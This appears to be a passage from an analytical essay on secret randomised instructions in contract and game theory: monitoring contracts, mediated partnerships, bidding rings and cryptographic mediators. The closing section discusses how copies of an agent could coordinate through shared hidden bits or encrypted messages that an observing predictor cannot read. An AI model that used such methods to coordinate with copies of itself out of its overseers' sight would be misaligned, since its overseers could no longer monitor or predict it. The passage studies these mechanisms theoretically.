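Secrecy can also help a designer detect disobedience. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), a restaurant owner, Ann, pays Bob to check the till against the bills every night. She can't tell whether he has checked it. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would make him report one every night, and a fixed wage would let him skip the work. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

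Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten, checking costs Bob 5, and there are no other mismatches. If Bob never checks and always reports that the till balances, he collects his wage 90% of the time. Checking raises that to 100%, which gains him a tenth of his wage on average, so checking is worthwhile if his wage is at least 50. If Ann took money every other night, a wage of 10 would be enough.

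Rahman then considers a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 and monitoring costs Robinson 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. The owner would like Friday to work nearly always and Robinson to monitor rarely. The owner privately tells Friday to work with probability *m* and to shirk otherwise, and independently tells Robinson to monitor with probability *s* and to rest otherwise. He pays neither of them on days when he tells Robinson to rest. With *m* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, the payments on the other days are as follows.

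| Friday's secret instruction | Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Robinson gets 1.11, Friday gets 10 | Neither gets anything |
| Shirk | Neither gets anything | Robinson gets 10 |

Robinson gets 1/*m* or 1/(1 − *m*) for a report that matches Friday's instruction. If he monitors and reports truthfully, he averages

0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

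If Robinson rests, he saves the effort, worth 1, but has to guess the instruction. Either guess earns him 1 on average, so he gets 2 in total, the same as if he monitors. He is therefore willing to monitor, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer it. Friday doesn't know whether Robinson is monitoring. Working gives Friday a 10% chance of being paid 10, which on average just covers his effort.

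The owner has to keep Friday's instruction secret from Robinson and make Robinson's pay depend on it. An earlier version of the paper, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2009), explains why paying Robinson based on his report alone fails. If Friday works on 90% of days, Robinson can rest every day and say "worked" 90% of the time. His reports then have the same frequencies as honest ones, so no payment based on them alone can make him monitor. If his pay also depends on the secret instruction, no such plan goes undetected. Rahman compares the contract to hide and seek in which the monitor hides first and the owner seeks second, although they actually move at the same time. Robinson is caught if he plans to say "worked" without looking and Friday was told to shirk, or if he plans to say "shirked" and Friday was told to work.

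As *m* approaches 1 and *s* approaches 0, Friday almost always works and Robinson almost always rests, but some payments grow without bound. At *m* = 0.99, the owner has to pay Robinson 100 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked. Rahman treats the limit as a benchmark because real payments may have a ceiling. Less extreme versions of the scheme are common. Airport security agencies smuggle fake weapons past their own screeners, and employers who pay people online to judge the quality of images include some images whose quality they already know.

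### A secret principal

A secret instruction can help even when everyone sees the result of the work. *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) considers *n* partners who each work or shirk. Their joint output is either good or bad, and is more likely to be good if more of them work. Any money one partner receives has to come from the others. Earlier papers had shown that no division of money based on output alone can get all the partners to work, even approximately.

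Obara and Rahman add a mediator who usually tells everyone to work and then lets no money change hands. With a small probability ε, the mediator secretly tells one partner, chosen at random, to shirk. That partner becomes the "secret principal" and pays *k* to each of the others if output is good. Let *P*(*j*) be the probability of good output when *j* partners work, and *c* the cost of working. A partner who hears "work" will obey if

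ε · (*n* − 1)/*n* · *k* · [*P*(*n* − 1) − *P*(*n* − 2)] ≥ *c*.

For example, suppose there are three partners, working costs each of them 1, and ε is 10%. The probability of good output is 0.9 if all three work, 0.8 if two do and 0.5 if only one does. The condition becomes 0.02*k* ≥ 1, so *k* must be at least 50. When *k* is 50, the secret principal expects to pay out 80 if he shirks as instructed. If he worked, he would expect to pay out 90 and would also bear the cost of 1, so he obeys too. All three partners work 90% of the time. A higher *k* would allow a smaller ε.

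The general requirement in *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) is that profitable deviations be attributable, meaning that the partners can behave in some way that statistically identifies an individual as innocent. A mediator helps because it can use different instructions to attribute different deviations. According to *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design*, Myerson's 1982 framework already includes contracts of this kind, and the two become equivalent if the contracts may be random.

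### When the players share what they know

If Friday tells Robinson his instruction, the contract stops working. When the owner has told Robinson to monitor and Friday to work, Friday can shirk and Robinson can rest and report that Friday worked. Both still get paid, and each saves an effort worth 1. Rahman admits this weakness but points out that an equilibrium in which they don't talk still exists.

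Other models allow for such deals. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of guardians who each monitor the next, where neighbours can agree to cancel a punishment in return for a bribe. If rewards and punishments are bounded, monitoring fails. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a possible remedy that uses another secret. The designer randomises the monitor's incentives and tells only the monitor the result. Someone who wants to bribe the monitor then doesn't know how large a bribe is needed, which can make a deal harder to reach, depending on what else the two of them know.

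Recommendations may also leak without any deal. *Games with Information Constraints* requires recommendations to be obedient in a more robust sense when information spills over from one player to another. In Chicken, if both drivers always learn both recommendations, the mediator can never usefully recommend (Y, Y), and the best fair payoff falls from 3⅓ to 3, the same as with a public coin.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

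Players without a trusted mediator may be able to imitate one by exchanging encrypted messages. In Chicken, the two drivers need to pick one of the pairs (Y, Y), (Y, D) and (D, Y) at random so that each learns only his own part. Dodis and colleagues give a protocol for this in which one driver acts as the Preparer and the other as the Chooser.

1. The Preparer shuffles the list of pairs, encrypts the two parts of each pair separately, and sends the encrypted list to the Chooser.
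2. The Chooser picks a pair at random. He re-randomises the encryption of the Preparer's part, so that the Preparer can't recognise which pair it came from. He also adds a secret random number to his own part, which the encryption scheme lets him do without decrypting it. He sends both parts back.
3. The Preparer decrypts both. He reads his own move, but the Chooser's move is still masked by the random number, so he returns it unread.
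4. The Chooser subtracts the number and reads his move.

The Chooser doesn't know the order of the shuffled list, and the Preparer doesn't know which pair the Chooser picked. This version works if both follow the steps. To catch cheating, each also has to give zero-knowledge proofs, which show the other that he followed the steps without revealing anything else.

Dodis and colleagues prove that players can replace the mediator in this way for any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game. They assume that the players can communicate before the game, that neither has the computing power to break the encryption, and that secure two-party protocols exist. Cryptography can't force a player to make the move he draws, so the obedience conditions still apply.

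It can't force him to finish the protocol either. If one player catches the other cheating, he punishes him by holding him to the lowest payoff he can. In Chicken, he does this by daring, which leaves the cheater with at most 1. Even a driver who has drawn "yield" expects 2.5 if he obeys, and cheating undetected earns him at most 5, so he will cheat only if his chance of escaping detection is above 3/8. In other games, the punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out. Dodis and colleagues concede that the threat may then be empty, though a Nash equilibrium can rest on empty threats.

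Larger groups can replace a mediator without encryption. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four players can do so by talking privately. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), *n* players can do so even if up to *k* of them may deviate together, provided that *n* is greater than 3*k*. Its equilibria are sequential, which is stricter than Nash because players must behave rationally even after unexpected events. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) also allows for *t* players who may behave arbitrarily, which raises the sufficient number of players to more than 3*k* + 3*t*. With *k* + 3*t* players or fewer, the group can't in general replace the mediator, even with cryptography. Bárány's method also requires the mediator's probabilities to be ratios of whole numbers, a restriction that *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) aims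 to remove.

Generating a shared random string is easier than the task in Chicken. If both parts of every pair are the same, the protocol reduces to an ordinary joint coin toss. Dodis and colleagues call this a degenerate case because the players have nothing to hide from each other. The players may still want to hide the toss from an outsider, as bidders sometimes do.

### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who secretly agree not to compete in an auction. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 100 and the seller sets a minimum price of 50. If they compete, they push the price up to about 100 and gain almost nothing. If they instead use a shared random list to choose which of them bids 50 while the other stays out, each gains 25 on average and the seller receives about 50 less.

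The ring has an obedience problem of its own. The bidder who is supposed to stay out could bid 51 and gain 49. He has no reason to do this if the members share their profits equally and can enforce the arrangement. If they can't, the threat of losing future profits may be enough. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next auction, and suppose that a single betrayal ends the ring for good. Staying out then pays if

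25δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which holds when δ is at least two thirds.

In their 1992 paper *Bidding Rings*, the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan analysed rings whose members don't know one another's valuations. They found that if the members can't pay one another, they can do no better than submit identical bids. The seller then chooses the winner at random, so the ring doesn't need a random list. In the example with two bidders, identical bids of 50 also earn each bidder 25 on average. If the members can pay one another, they in effect hold a second auction among themselves.

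But identical bids look suspicious, and a shared secret lets the ring vary them. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment rotated the lowest bid among themselves according to a schedule known as the "phases of the moon". A buyer who knew the schedule's fixed formula could have predicted who would bid lowest. A list of names drawn at random would have had no formula to discover.

The seller may gain little from knowing which bidder the list names. Once he suspects that the two bidders are colluding, he can raise the minimum price to just under 100, whoever is due to win. So the bidders mainly need to hide that they are colluding. In the coffee-shop game, by contrast, Bob knows Alice's full policy but can't exploit it, because he doesn't know the draw.

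Collusion in games against a guessing opponent is closer to the coffee-shop game. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) studies teams that can plan together beforehand but can't talk during play, such as colluders in poker or bidding. The teammates are neural networks that all receive the same random signal as an extra input. The signal has no meaning at first, and the networks learn in training which action to take for each of its values. In the simplest example, the naming game with two teammates and two options, the signal raises the team's success rate from a quarter to a half.

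### Comparison with an agent's copies

The comparison with copies that follows is our own.

| | Mediator in Chicken | Owner with Robinson and Friday | Bidding ring | Copies with shared hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the secret | The mediator, or the players through a protocol | The owner | The ring | The precursor, or the agent before copying |
| Who holds it | The mediator holds all of it, and each driver his own part | The owner holds all of it, and each worker his own instruction | Every member | Every copy |
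| From whom it is hidden | The other driver | Mainly Robinson | The seller | The predictor or opponent |
| Whether obedience needs incentives | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless members share the profits | No, if the copies have one goal |
| Whether the excluded party can run a holder | Not in the standard model | Not in the standard model | Not in the standard model | Often |

Of the three economic cases, the ring is the most like a set of copies, because its members all hold the same string and hide it from an outsider. A mediator instead splits the secret among the players. Its instructions, like serial numbers, give each copy a different input, which a shared string can't do. In the game that pays $1 when two copies press different buttons, a mediator could tell one copy to press left and the other right, so the copies would earn the dollar every time.

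Copies with one goal also don't need individual incentives to obey, so they avoid the payoff a mediator gives up to provide them. If two copies play Chicken against each other and care about their combined payoff, both yield and get 4 each, while no mediator can get separately motivated drivers above 3⅓ each. The copies don't need a string in this game, because nobody is trying to outguess them. If each copy cared only about its own payoff, the result would depend on its decision theory. An updateless agent would still yield, because that is the best policy for two copies that must follow the same one. A copy that used causal decision theory and expected the other to yield would dare, so the obedience conditions would apply to it as they do to the drivers.

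The last row of the table matters most for secrecy. Under Rahman's contract, Robinson can learn Friday's instruction only by monitoring him, unless Friday reveals it. Suppose Robinson could run a copy of Friday made after the owner had given the instruction. He could then rest, run the copy to see whether the copy worked, and report accordingly. He would collect 2 on average and save an effort worth 1, for a total of 3 instead of the 2 he gets by monitoring. Multiplying his payments by any number would not give him a reason to monitor, because he would collect the larger payments without monitoring.

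If the copy were available only with probability *q*, higher payments could still get Robinson to monitor. If the owner multiplies the payments by *K*, Robinson earns 2*K* by monitoring and 1 + *K*(1 + *q*) by resting, so he does at least as well by monitoring if *K* is at least 1/(1 − *q*). At a *q* of 90%, the owner has to pay ten times as much. Robinson would learn nothing from a copy of Friday made before the owner gave the instruction, just as Omega can't learn an agent's string from a copy that never received it.

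The protocol that replaces a mediator has the same weakness. Copies that can exchange messages and toss private coins could use encryption to agree on a new string during play, even if Omega reads every message. But if Omega can run a copy that already holds the string, it can find out what the agent will do without breaking the encryption.
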